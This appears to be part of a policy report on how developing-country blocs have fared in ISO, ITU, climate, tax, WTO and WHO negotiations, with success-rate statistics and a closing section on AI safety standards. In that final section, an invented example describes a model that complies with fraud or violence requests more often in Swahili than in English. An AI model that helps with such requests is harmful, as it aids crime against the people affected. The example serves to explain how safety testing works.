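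The two conferences held so far offer little evidence that the absence of the United States helps poorer states, although in theory consensus should be easier without a country that resisted binding targets and liability for most of three decades. Oil exporters still object to language on fossil fuels, and the remaining donors have a reason to promise less, since they would have to cover the American share. The Trump administration cancelled about $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund in 2025, according to Argus Media's *US exits UN climate change bodies, climate fund* (2026), and gave up its seat on the fund's board in January 2026. At the IMO, where the United States remains a member, it helped stop a rule that most governments wanted.

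Two conferences are too few to settle the question, and the United States may not stay absent. American governors and members of Congress told delegates in Antalya that their country would return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). The Marshall Islands' environment minister said there that his country looked to the United States for leadership.

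Table: the eight attempts in the climate negotiations and at the IMO.

| Attempt | Demand | Highest outcome level | In force today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto targets, 1995 to 1997 | Binding targets for rich countries only | 3 | No. The last targets expired in 2020, and every party to the Paris Agreement now submits a plan |
| 20 percent cut, 1994 to 1997 | Rich countries to cut carbon dioxide by 20 percent by 2005 | 1 | No. The date passed |
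| 1.5°C limit, 2009 to 2015 | A lower limit on global warming | 3 | Yes, as a goal of the Paris Agreement |
| Loss and damage, 1991 to 2022 | Liability, then a fund | 2 | Yes. The fund has under $800 million in pledges. The Paris decision excludes liability |
| Climate finance, 2008 to 2024 | A share of rich countries' income, then $1.3 trillion a year | 2 | Yes. The goal is $300 billion a year by 2035 |
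| Carbon-market accounting, 2015 to 2021 | No double counting, and deductions for adaptation and extra cuts | 3 | Yes. The deductions apply only in the UN-supervised market |
| Reporting rules, 2015 to 2018 | Lighter duties for poorer states | 3 | Yes |
| Shipping levy, from 2021 | A flat charge on each tonne that ships emit | 1 | No. Governments have twice postponed a weaker scheme, and talks resume in April 2027 |

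## Drafting committees at ISO, IEC and the ITU

A few dozen engineers settle most of a technical standard's content a year or more before the vote. By the final meeting it is usually too late for a small delegation to change the wording, whereas in the climate talks one can sometimes win a phrase on the last night.

### How committees write a standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, share a rulebook that also governs their joint committee on AI. A standard normally starts when a national standards body submits a proposal, often with an outline or first draft. The relevant committee's participating members then vote, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour must also name an expert to do the work. If 24 members vote, 16 can approve a proposal,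 but it fails if only four of them can provide an expert.

The experts form a working group, where they speak for themselves and seek agreement without voting. Anyone who arrives with a drafted clause has a large advantage, because the others spend their time amending it. The full committee then comments on the draft, and ISO's comment form has a column for replacement wording. A working group may have to handle several hundred comments in a few days, and it can easily reject one that offers no replacement wording or that nobody in the room defends.

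Every full member of ISO can vote on an enquiry draft over twelve weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if the member gives a technical reason. If 60 members vote, 16 reasoned objections stop the draft. A bloc could organise that many, but it would mostly just delay the draft, because the same working group would rewrite it. If the comments lead to technical changes, members then vote yes or no on a final text.

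The ITU's standards arm has ten study groups, which work from written proposals, called contributions, for new drafts or changes to existing ones. Both governments and companies can submit them. *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation* (Klotz 2023) cites two political scientists who found that people who join the technical work have many more chances to shape a standard than those who only comment at the enquiry stage.

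A finished ITU draft takes one of two routes. On most technical subjects, members have four weeks to comment, and if nobody raises a substantial problem, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote. If a draft has regulatory or policy consequences, the ITU first asks all member states whether the study group may consider it for approval. A single government can then block approval at the meeting. Governments sometimes argue about which route a draft should take. In July 2026, according to a document list from ITU (2026), Russia and the United States asked to move a draft on quantum encryption networks from the quick route to the slow one.

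### The phone registry that governments refused

Late objections can also defeat a text that developing countries wrote. Every mobile phone has a 15-digit identity number, which networks check to block stolen and counterfeit phones. Counterfeiters respond by reprogramming phones with new numbers. A national register can detect a number that is in the wrong format or already in use on another phone, but not one that looks valid and that the manufacturer never put on a phone. The proposed remedy was a global registry, to which manufacturers or governments would supply the numbers they had issued.

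ITU's *Technical requirement and implementation strategy for Global International Mobile Equipment Identity Registry* lists the project's supporters as India and its state telecoms laboratory C-DOT, Indonesia, Bhutan and seven African states. All ten countries belong to the Group of 77. Study Group 11, which covers counterfeit devices, registered the project in October 2023. India's Department of Telecommunications submitted a text in February 2026 and asked the group to move it forward (*Proposal to advance the baseline text and determine the draft Recommendation*, 2026). The group, chaired by an Indian official, did so in March, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 3-11 March 2026)* (2026). At the same meeting it approved a related Recommendation on the registers that individual countries keep.

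The ITU listed the registry draft for its quick approval route in 2024 but had moved it to the slow one by April 2025. The draft then went to member states, which had until 2 July 2026 to reply. At least 70 percent of the replies had to support considering it (ITU, 2026). Fewer than 70 percent did, and on 27 July the ITU announced that the group had not approved the draft (ITU, 2026).

The ITU has not said publicly which governments objected or why. In 2025, the group exchanged letters about the draft with the GSMA, the industry association that allocates number ranges to phone models. The ITU's public list includes only the letters' titles, so the GSMA's position is unknown.

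A large bloc can reach 70 percent of replies without much difficulty. If only the ten supporters had said yes, five objections would have stopped the draft. With ten more governments in favour, stopping it would have taken nine. Returning a form takes a ministry little effort, but too few friendly ministries seem to have done so. Even if the draft had passed the consultation, one opponent could still have blocked its approval at the July meeting.

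The count excludes the draft for now. The group could still revise it before the five-year limit ends in October 2028. The July meeting did agree guidelines on counterfeit and stolen phones in the African region, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 14-22 July 2026)* (2026), but they are not binding.

### Who takes part

Few developing countries get as far as India did, because most have hardly anyone on the drafting committees. The World Bank surveyed 116 national standards bodies about their work in 2024. Its figures appear to be averages per body.

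| Countries by income | Bodies surveyed | ISO and IEC committees joined | Delegates sent to ISO committee meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| Lower-middle | 28 | 41 | 14 |
| Upper-middle | 34 | 125 | 65 |
| High | 41 | 228 | 525 |

A standards body in a high-income country joins about 11 times as many committees as one in a low-income country but sends about 58 times as many delegates, so counts of committee seats understate the gap in participation. If a body in a low-income country has seats on 20 committees and sends nine delegates a year, it can't follow most of those committees closely.

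The World Bank (2025) attributes developing countries' limited part in drafting standards to a lack of money and expertise. The workload is also large, since the main standards bodies issued more than 7,000 standards in 2024. The Bank advises the poorest countries to adapt international standards to local conditions, align with them as their capacity grows, and write their own once they are richer. This is a sensible way to use a few engineers, but the first standards for a new technology may be decades old by the time such a country is ready to write any.

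Attendance at the ITU is also thin. The July meeting of Study Group 11 drew 196 delegates from 42 of the ITU's 194 member states. The group's vice-chairs don't always attend either. The Rwandan vice-chair missed the March and July meetings, and the Kenyan vice-chair missed the July one.

Klotz collected 49,076 contributions to the ITU's study groups between January 2000 and September 2022 and traced each to its author's home country. The 807 authors included 153 governments, so about 40 member governments don't appear.

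| Country | Organisations contributing | Contributions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78 | 16,952 | 35% |
| Republic of Korea | 15 | 5,963 | 12% |
| United States | 132 | 4,479 | 9% |

These numbers measure effort better than influence. They don't show how much of a contribution survived into the final text, and a company can spread one idea over several documents. American firms also do much of their standards work elsewhere, such as in the Internet Engineering Task Force, so a low share at the ITU doesn't mean they have little influence over how networks operate.

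### Programmes to widen participation

Poorer members have complained about their position at ISO since the first wave of decolonisation. At first they cared less about the "threads, bolts and nuts" that filled its agenda than about problems of their own. *Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes ISO's response. It created a committee on developing-country matters in 1961, a cheaper class of membership in 1964 and a cheaper one still in 1992. In 1980 its council recommended that members keep developing countries in mind for six council seats. A programme that began in 1985 offered training, free manuals and sponsorship to attend technical meetings. Since 2003 ISO's rules have provided for "twinning", in which a richer and a poorer member share a task such as leading a working group.

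Neither ISO's cheaper memberships nor the IEC's scheme for poorer countries, which began in 2001, places engineers in working groups. The ISO memberships mainly let countries follow its work, with far fewer rights than full members. The IEC scheme gives countries free standards to adopt and lets them comment on drafts, but not vote.

The best evidence that twinning made a difference is ISO 26000, a 2010 guide to the social responsibility of companies and other organisations. Brazil's and Sweden's standards bodies led the work together, and experts from 99 countries took part, most of them developing countries. Exporters in poorer countries feared foreign buyers would use the guide to demand another certificate, and the text says it is not for certification. Many large companies also wanted to avoid certification, so the case is only weak evidence of developing countries' influence. India,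 Cuba and the United States were among the five members that voted against the final draft.

Delimatsis and colleagues do not report any standard whose content changed because of the other measures. Their account is based on eleven interviews with current and former ISO officials and examines how ISO adapted and survived. The measures seem to have helped it do so, since they kept developing countries in the organisation.

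At the ITU, poorer members asked for help with what they called the standardisation gap. The 2002 plenipotentiary conference in Marrakesh passed a resolution on it, and in 2004 the standards assembly in Florianópolis, Brazil, agreed on a programme. The programme pays for some delegates' travel, teaches officials how to write and present a contribution, and supports regional groups within the study groups. Of these, the regional groups seem most likely to affect the content of standards, because neighbouring countries can use them to prepare joint contributions. Neither of Study Group 11's two regional groups met between November 2025 and July 2026.

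This is the seventh ITU attempt in the count. It scores 2 because it produced a programme, which is still running. The major powers did not resist it, since training officials took nothing away from their own companies. There is little sign that the programme changed who writes the standards. China's share of contributions rose more than any other country's after 2004, but Chinese companies did not need travel grants.

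### What tax officials achieved with expertise

Some poorer states have changed technical rules without many people or much economic weight, and the clearest cases come from talks on corporate tax. Committees at the OECD write the guidelines that most governments use to decide where a multinational company's profits are taxable. Since 2016 non-members have joined the talks through the Inclusive Framework, which has more than 140 members and promises them an "equal footing". Interviews with 48 experts and negotiators, and attendance records for 2015 to 2019, show what happened in unusual detail.

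The working groups usually brought together 10 to 30 experts in Paris. Countries outside the OECD made up almost three-quarters of the members but less than a quarter of those attending. Excluding the G20's large emerging economies, non-OECD countries were 67 percent of the members and 11 percent of those attending. Many of their governments could pay for only a few trips, and one or two officials had to follow several committees alongside their jobs at home.

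One supposed victory for lower-income countries concerned the taxation of commodity sales. Suppose the market price of copper is $9,000 a tonne, and a mining company in Zambia sells 10,000 tonnes to its own trading arm abroad at $8,000. The company has moved $10 million of profit out of Zambia. Zambia and several Latin American countries base the tax on the published market price instead. In 2015 the OECD added a weaker version of this method to its guidelines. Official accounts, including one from the African Tax Administration Forum, a network of African tax authorities, credited the change to lower-income countries. Negotiators credited it to Argentina and other large emerging economies. Most lower-income countries in the talks joined as observers in January 2015, after the draft came out, and the text became weaker after that.

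African officials did better in 2018. The OECD has a method for taxing branches that treats each one as a separate company dealing with its head office. A branch that earns $10 million could deduct, say, a $3 million notional charge from head office, leaving $7 million for the host country to tax. Most African countries are hosts and did not want the method. When the OECD drafted new guidance on branch profits, African delegates raised their concerns several times without success. They then withheld their agreement when the working group was about to finish. The final guidance includes a sentence stating that it does not extend the method to countries that have not adopted it. A smaller rich country had made the same objection earlier but gave up when the others outnumbered it.

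The third change came early in a negotiation instead of at the end. In 2018 and 2019, governments discussed how to tax digital companies that sell in a country without an office there. The G24, a group of developing countries that works on financial questions, proposed that a company with enough online sales, users and data in a country should be taxable there. A formula based on sales, assets, employees and users would then divide up its profits. The OECD's compromise text included none of the proposal's main technical parts, but it did include a simpler method of taxing routine sales and marketing work. An official involved in the drafting said this method would not have been there without pressure from developing countries. OECD staff also began to call G24 negotiators and send them papers before meetings.

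Having many countries on one side made little difference in these talks because nobody was counting votes and most of the members were absent. Expertise mattered because the arguments depended on the details of existing rules. In 2018 the African delegates knew which sentence would hurt them and which would fix the problem, so the others could accept their wording without reopening the whole text. They also spoke for the 38 members of the African Tax Administration Forum, whose technical committee, created in 2015, met before the main sessions to agree a position. The same few people kept coming back, so delegates from other countries came to know and trust them, and sometimes told them privately what their own governments could not support in public.

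Factors other than expertise also mattered. The African delegates could withhold consensus, and rich countries could still use the branch method among themselves. The G24's digital proposal had the backing of a very large market because India chaired the group at the time. The evidence also covers only changes already credited to developing countries, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. But African officials went from a marginal role in 2015 to winning a real concession in 2018 without any change in their countries' economic weight, which suggests that skill and preparation made much of the difference.

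### China's rise as a drafter

In 2002, when China was a lower-middle-income country, its organisations wrote about 4 percent of the ITU's contributions. By Klotz's count, their share reached 31 percent in 2010 and 55 percent in 2021. A developing country can therefore become the main contributor to a body's standards within twenty years.

Most other developing countries could not influence ITU standards the way China has. Five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE and three state-owned network operators) wrote almost a quarter of all contributions the ITU received from 2000 to 2022. They make equipment or run networks for more than a billion customers, and a standard that matches their designs saves them money and raises their rivals' costs. Some Chinese local governments have also paid firms for work on international standards. Kenya and Nepal have no companies with a similar reason to keep engineers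 in Geneva.

Korea's approach seems a little easier to copy. Its 15 organisations submitted more contributions than 132 American ones, and the most active was ETRI, a public research institute. India used its state laboratory, C-DOT, when it tried to write the phone registry standard. Countries that can't afford a laboratory could pool a handful of specialists, as the African tax authorities did.

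Chinese drafting doesn't necessarily help other developing countries. They may get cheaper network equipment, but Chinese companies write contributions to suit their own products. China was not among the listed supporters of the phone registry, although its factories make most of the world's phones and would have had to supply many of the numbers.

Heavy drafting also does not guarantee success for China. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile and China Unicom, working with a Chinese ministry, presented "New IP" at the ITU, a plan to redesign the internet's basic protocol. Critics said it would give governments more control over what people do online, and the ITU never adopted it. Huawei was the ITU's most active corporate contributor, but this did not protect it from the United States, which in May 2019 had barred American companies from selling it parts without a licence.

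## The combined success rates and what raises or lowers them

The record contains 32 attempts by developing-country blocs, including the ITU's programme on the standardisation gap and the IMO shipping levy, which is grouped with the climate cases. Three were attempts to block a change, and the other 29 were demands for one. For each outcome level, the table shows how many of the 29 reached that level or a higher one.

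| Body | Demands | Level 1 or higher | Level 2 or higher | Level 3 or higher | Level 4 | Successful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 6 | 6 (100%) | 5 (83%) | 2 (33%) | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| World Summit | 5 | 5 (100%) | 2 (40%) | 0 | 0 | None tried |
| ICANN | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) | 2 (67%) | 0 | 1 of 1, since lapsed |
| WIPO | 7 | 6 (86%) | 4 (57%) | 2 (29%) | 1 (14%) | 1 of 1 |
| Climate talks and IMO | 8 | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) | 4 (50%) | 0 | None tried |
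| All | 29 | 28 (97%) | 20 (69%) | 10 (34%) | 1 (3%) | 2 of 3 |

Only one demand, for exclusive compulsory licences on patents, got nothing, and the other 97 percent won at least non-binding words. That rate is useless for forecasting, because campaigns that won nothing rarely have a published history. The next two columns are more useful. About two-thirds of the demands produced at least a forum, fund or programme, and about a third changed a rule. Only the Marrakesh Treaty for blind readers changed what powerful states did.

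Nine of the ten demands that changed a rule have a clear starting date. Those nine took two to nine years to change the rule, with a median of five.

### Estimating a rate from 29 demands

None of the five demands at the World Summit changed a rule, so the raw rate there is zero. Nobody should conclude that a sixth demand would have had no chance. A common correction for small samples adds half a success and half a failure to the record:

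estimate = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

Here k is the number of successes and n is the number of attempts. For the World Summit, this gives 0.5 ÷ 6, or 8 percent.

The formula is Bayesian. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a probability distribution over all possible success rates that carries about as much weight as one extra attempt. After k successes in n attempts, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5. The estimate is its mean, and the 95 percent interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

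Ten of the 29 demands changed a rule. Adding half a success and half a failure gives an estimated success rate of 10.5 ÷ 30, or 35 percent. A spreadsheet's BETA.INV function with parameters 10.5 and 19.5 gives a range of 19 to 53 percent.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends either this interval or the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer. It also shows that, with 12 attempts and a true rate of 50 percent, the usual textbook 95 percent interval contains the true rate only 85 percent of the time. The Wilson interval for the 10 rule changes runs from 20 to 53 percent, so the choice between the two recommended methods hardly matters here.

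| Outcome | Successes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least non-binding words | 28 of 29 | 95% | 85% to over 99% |
| At least a forum, fund or programme | 20 of 29 | 68% | 51% to 83% |
| At least a changed rule | 10 of 29 | 35% | 19% to 53% |
| Changed conduct | 1 of 29 | 5% | Under 1% to 15% |
| Successful block | 2 of 3 | 63% | 18% to 96% |

The estimates for single bodies are much less precise. The interval for a changed rule runs from 8 to 71 percent at the ITU and from 20 to 80 percent in the climate group. These ranges overlap too much to show which body is more favourable to blocs. The estimate for attempts to block a rule is nearly worthless as a number. Under the stricter rate, which drops lapsed results, only one attempt in three succeeded.

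The intervals allow for chance but not for missing cases. If ten defeats went unrecorded, the rate for changed rules would fall to 26 percent and the rate for at least a new forum or fund to 51 percent.

### Demands that would have changed technical content

AI safety standards are technical documents, so past demands to change technical rules may be a better comparison than the full set of 29. Six of the 29 would have altered a specification, a method of measurement or the contents of an application form: the plan for guaranteed orbital positions, non-Latin domain names, carbon-market accounting, the climate reporting rules, disclosure of origin in patent applications and the disclosure clause in the design treaty. Four of these six changed a rule, for an estimated success rate of 64 percent, with an interval of 29 to 92 percent. Six of the other 23 demands changed a rule, for an estimated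 rate of 27 percent.

The 64 percent depends on which cases are counted. Without the two disclosure demands, which were partly legal matters, the record is four out of four. Counting the rejected phone registry, currently excluded, as a failure would make it four out of seven, or 56 percent.

A more serious problem is that none of the demands in the six cases went through an ISO or IEC drafting committee. Diplomats or ICANN's board made the final decision every time. Published accounts seldom cover defeats in drafting committees, so the technical rate probably omits more failures than the others do. It seems safer to treat 64 percent as an upper limit for drafting committees than as a typical result.

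### Testing the count

Several scores could reasonably have been different. A strict coder would lower the scores for the 2012 telecommunications treaty, .africa and the 1.5°C limit, and would split the demand on loss and damage so that the rejected claim for liability counted separately. By that count, 7 of 30 demands changed a rule. A generous coder would raise the scores for the ITU's development sector and climate finance, and would score the chip, genetic resources and design treaties from the day governments adopted them. That coder would also split the demand on internet oversight and credit the bloc with the American withdrawal, bringing the count to 16 of 30.

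| Version of the count | Demands that changed a rule | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main count | 10 of 29 | 35% |
| Every doubtful case scored strictly | 7 of 30 | 24% |
| Every doubtful case scored generously | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Only the three WIPO treaties rescored | 13 of 29 | 45% |
| Lapsed results removed | 9 of 29 | 32% |
| Without the ITU | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| Without the World Summit | 10 of 24 | 42% |
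| Without ICANN | 8 of 26 | 31% |
| Without WIPO | 8 of 22 | 37% |
| Without the climate group | 6 of 21 | 30% |

The rate thus ranges from 24 to 53 percent depending on how individual cases are judged, nearly as wide a range as the one due to chance. The largest single source of this variation is whether a treaty that too few states have joined counts as a changed rule, which is a question of principle. Leaving out one body at a time changes the rate less, to between 30 and 42 percent. The rate for winning at least a new forum, fund or programme varies less, from 60 to 82 percent between the strict and generous codings and from 65 to 74 percent when one body is left out.

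The intervals also assume that the demands were independent of one another, but they weren't. The same delegations negotiated under the same rules for years, and one result often affected the next. The Internet Governance Forum was a consolation for losing on oversight, and WIPO's members agreed at the same time to call the conferences on genetic resources and on designs.

Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by using a smaller effective sample size. For n cases in clusters that average m cases, with a correlation of r between cases in the same cluster, the effective sample size is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r). The 29 demands are spread across five bodies, so m is 5.8. Nobody has measured r, but if it were 0.2, the 29 demands would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones. The interval for the rate at which demands changed a rule would then widen to roughly 14 to 58 percent.

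### Conditions that go with success

The next table sorts the same 29 demands in three ways. A demand counts as costly if, as the bloc first made it, it would have taken money, control or market rights from rich states or their companies, or put new duties on them. Backing means that the United States or the EU supported the demand, or a weaker version of it, before the decision.

| Condition | Demands | Level 2 or higher | Level 3 or higher |
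|---|---|---|---|
| Members can vote (ITU, IMO) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Consensus (World Summit, WIPO, climate talks) | 19 | 12 | 6 |
| Private board (ICANN) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Low cost to rich states | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| High cost to rich states | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Backing from the United States or the EU | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| No such backing | 21 | 14 | 7 |

The decision rule made little difference. Demands changed a rule in 2 of 7 cases where states could vote and in 6 of 19 where they needed consensus. Demands succeeded more often at ICANN, but all three there required little of rich states, so the count can't separate the effect of ICANN's board from the effect of making small demands. Voting does change what a bloc can put into a text, as with the 2012 telecommunications treaty, but opponents can still refuse to sign.

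The cases divide more clearly by how much each demand required of the other side. Nine required little: the ITU's development sector and its standardisation programme, the Internet Governance Forum, non-Latin domain names, .africa, cheaper domain applications, the Marrakesh Treaty, carbon-market accounting and the climate reporting rules. All nine produced at least a forum or programme, and five changed a rule. Of the 20 demands that required more, only five changed a rule.

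No unwilling major power bore most of the burden in any of those five cases. The satellite powers could spare the bands in the orbital plan, hardly anyone used the copyright Appendix, and the 1.5°C goal requires only that countries make efforts to meet it. The United States stayed out of both the Kyoto Protocol and the 2012 telecommunications treaty. The record has no example of a bloc imposing a lasting and burdensome rule on a major power that opposed it.

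A weakness of this classification is that the coder already knew the outcomes, and a concession can easily seem minor in hindsight. American officials did not describe a binding treaty for blind readers as a minor concession in 2009, when they were offering a recommendation instead.

The apparent effect of backing from the United States or the EU depends on how two cases are coded. Rules changed in 3 of the 8 cases with such backing and 7 of the 21 without it. But the eight include internet oversight and the shipping levy, where the EU supported only weaker versions. If those two are counted as unbacked, the rates are 3 of 6 and 7 of 23, which would suggest that allies help a good deal. The effect of China's support is even harder to isolate, because China joined the Group of 77's position in most of the climate and World Summit cases.

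Success rates can't be broken down by expertise, because there is no comparable record of who prepared each demand and how well. The best evidence that expertise helps is still the African officials' success in the tax talks. Blind people's organisations helped write the Marrakesh proposal, and small islands had outside lawyers, but some campaigns that failed had similar help.

Opponents' ability to leave had its largest effect after the decision. Five of the ten rules that blocs changed do not bind the United States today. Two are treaties it never joined, and the other three are the 1.5°C goal, the carbon-market accounting and the reporting rules of the Paris Agreement, which it left. Opponents also moved talks elsewhere, as with chip designs and patents, or acted alone, as the FCC did on payments for international calls. Blocs kept more of their gains where leaving was difficult. For example,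 a satellite operator needs the ITU's register, and a company that wants a top-level domain must go through ICANN.

None of these comparisons is conclusive. If cost had no effect, a gap at least as large as 5 of 9 against 5 of 20 would still occur by chance about one time in five. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take around 40 demands in each group. Testing several conditions on the same 29 cases also makes it more likely that at least one will look important by chance. The conditions also overlap, because low-cost demands attract allies and give opponents less reason to leave.

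### A check against the World Trade Organization

The count above excludes the WTO, where coalition success has been studied separately. *The Bigger, the Better* (Cepaluni, Galdino and de Oliveira, 2012) collected case studies of 31 coalitions in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It counted a coalition as successful if the scholars who had studied it judged that it achieved most of its goals. Seventeen succeeded and 14 failed, a success rate of 55 percent by the estimate used above, with an interval of 38 to 71 percent.

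That figure falls between the 68 percent of demands that got at least a forum or fund and the 35 percent that changed a rule. The two counts agree only loosely because they measure different things. Cepaluni and colleagues counted avoiding a serious loss as success, so their figure combines blocking with other attempts. Some of their coalitions, such as the Australian-led Cairns Group of farm exporters, also included rich countries. They scored that group twice, as a success early in the Uruguay Round and as a failure after the United States and the European Community struck their own deal in November 1992. They acknowledge that they probably missed some coalitions that collapsed early, because they chose ones with clear goals and known members.

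Cepaluni and colleagues found that larger coalitions did better. They attribute this to consensus decision-making, under which a state that stands alone against a large group risks its reputation and may face informal retaliation. This fits the 1.5°C case, where the small islands gathered more than 100 governments before Paris, and the Bogotá claim, which eight states made and few others supported. Coalitions formed around a single issue also succeeded more often, in 12 of 19 cases compared with 5 of 12 for those with a broad agenda. They estimated an 87 percent probability that this difference was real, though it was not significant on a conventional test. They caution against applying their results to other institutions, since different rules produce different behaviour.

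Two disputes over drug patents show what can affect a coalition's chances. In the first, a group of ten developing countries known as the G-10 tried and failed to keep patents out of the Uruguay Round. In 2001, at the WTO's Doha conference, a larger coalition that included the African Group, Brazil and India asked governments to confirm that patent rules left them free to protect public health. Their argument was about people with HIV who could not afford treatment, which was easier to explain than the G-10's technical objections. American opposition had also softened. After the anthrax attacks that autumn, the US health department had threatened to license copies of Bayer's antibiotic ciprofloxacin unless the company lowered its price.

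The Doha declaration states that each member has "the right to grant compulsory licenses" and may decide the grounds for them. TRIPS had already allowed this, so the declaration mostly removed doubt. A country without drug factories still gained nothing from a licence to produce. In 2003 governments agreed on a waiver that let such countries import copies, and an amendment made it permanent in 2017. Rwanda, supplied from Canada, is the only country known to have imported medicines this way. The demand scores 3 on the outcome scale, and like several other successes at that level, the result cost little and has seen little use.

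Interviews with negotiators suggest a less favorable picture. *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO* (Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd, 2011) reported a widespread view that the poorest members' coalitions were better at getting issues onto the agenda than at securing results. Its clearest example is the Cotton Four, a group of West African countries that wanted rich countries to cut cotton subsidies. The four made cotton a fixed item in the Doha Round and received aid for their cotton sectors, but by 2011 they had won no cut in American subsidies, so their case would score 2.

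The G-20 group of developing countries, formed in 2003 to press for farm reform, had more influence on the talks. Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd credit Brazil's leadership, the economic size of the group's members and research from Brazilian institutes, which let the group put forward specific proposals. One diplomat told the researchers that a tiny state with a good drafter can win a debate at the WTO, but that this "isn't the same as winning in a negotiation". The G-20's members still found it harder to agree as the talks reached the final details.

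### A check against the pandemic agreement

At the World Health Organization, developing countries are seeking a deal in which they would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, and manufacturers that use them would provide part of the resulting vaccines and medicines. A bloc that offered local-language data in return for access to AI models would be proposing a similar trade.

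Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. In 2011 governments adopted a framework under which manufacturers that receive flu samples through the WHO sign contracts promising a share of their pandemic vaccines or other help. Indonesia had leverage because vaccine makers needed the virus itself.

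The WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its Article 12 would have participating manufacturers make 20 percent of their pandemic products available to the WHO as they produce them, at least half of that as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they have not finished. They missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. They can't begin to ratify the treaty until the annex is complete, according to The Jakarta Post's *gridlock as pandemic treaty talks fail to finish* (2026). After the latest round of talks ended on 13 November, governments again promised a text for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

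Developing countries have been unusually well organised in these talks. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties. Most belonged to the Africa Group or the Group for Equity, whose 33 members include China, India and Brazil. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) notes that the Assembly, in its extension, explicitly told negotiators to develop legally binding contracts, which makes a purely voluntary scheme harder to defend. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that by September almost every regional bloc was asking for such contracts.

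Negotiators are considering two designs. Under the Africa Group's model, countries and regions would keep control of samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. The EU's model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules and offer several kinds of access. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that contracts covering every user from the start of research would slow science and drive companies and researchers to other sources. Talks in September covered basic questions, such as which laboratories and databases would take part, and ended without consensus. Even so, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegates thought their positions were converging. Negotiating by consensus has itself drawn complaints,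 and Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Talks Extended* reports that Colombia argued in May that more time made no sense without a new negotiating method.

The main weakness of the developing countries' position is that companies may not need them. Once a laboratory posts a virus's genetic sequence in an open database, a manufacturer anywhere can start designing a vaccine from it. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it. This is true, but a company in a hurry might use the sequence without that access. The United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026 and would not be bound by the annex.

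*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing note for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, instead proposes that governments make the duty to share a condition of authorising a product for sale. A company needs that authorisation to sell in a country, whatever source it used for the virus, so nobody would have to prove which sample led to which vaccine. The condition would work best for governments with large markets, because a company might not apply in a small one. Poorer countries would therefore probably have to set the condition jointly or persuade the EU to set it.

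The demand scores 1 for now because governments cannot yet ratify the agreement, so it has changed no rule. The score would rise to 3 if governments finished the annex and 60 of them ratified the agreement. Adding this demand and the Doha declaration to the count would make 11 rule changes in 31 demands, or 35 percent, almost the same as before.

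## Who decides AI safety standards and tests, and what blocs have won so far

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, or behaves safely, such as by refusing to help with a crime. Testers choose a risk, write tasks that would reveal it, run the model on them, grade the answers and compare the score with a limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester writes 1,000 requests for help with fraud or violence and pays translators to put them into Swahili. The model complies with 30 of the English requests and 100 of the Swahili ones, so it fails 3 percent of the time in English and 10 percent in Swahili. If the limit is 5 percent, the model passes in English but fails in Swahili, and a developer that tests only in English would miss the failure.

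The tester can't save much by translating fewer requests. If the model failed 5 out of 50 requests in Swahili, the failure rate would still be 10 percent, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 4 to 21 percent, too wide to show whether the model meets the limit. With 1,000 requests and the same failure rate, the interval would be about 8 to 12 percent. Testers often use a second AI model to grade the answers, and it may misread Swahili, so Swahili speakers have to check a sample.

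Several kinds of body now decide which risks and languages AI safety tests cover, where to set the limit, who runs the tests, and whether a model that fails can go on sale. Poorer states have a formal vote in only two of these kinds of body.

### The committees that vote

ISO and the IEC write AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42, where each participating national standards body has one vote. China, India and a few African countries take part, and the American standards institute runs the secretariat. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers how an organisation should manage AI risks, including who is responsible, what records to keep and how often to review them. A company can get a certificate for following it. But the standard does not list the dangerous abilities a developer should test for or set the scores that count as too high, so a bloc could win a clause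 in it without changing the tests that matter most for advanced models. Poorer members also face the shortage of delegates that limits them in every ISO drafting committee.

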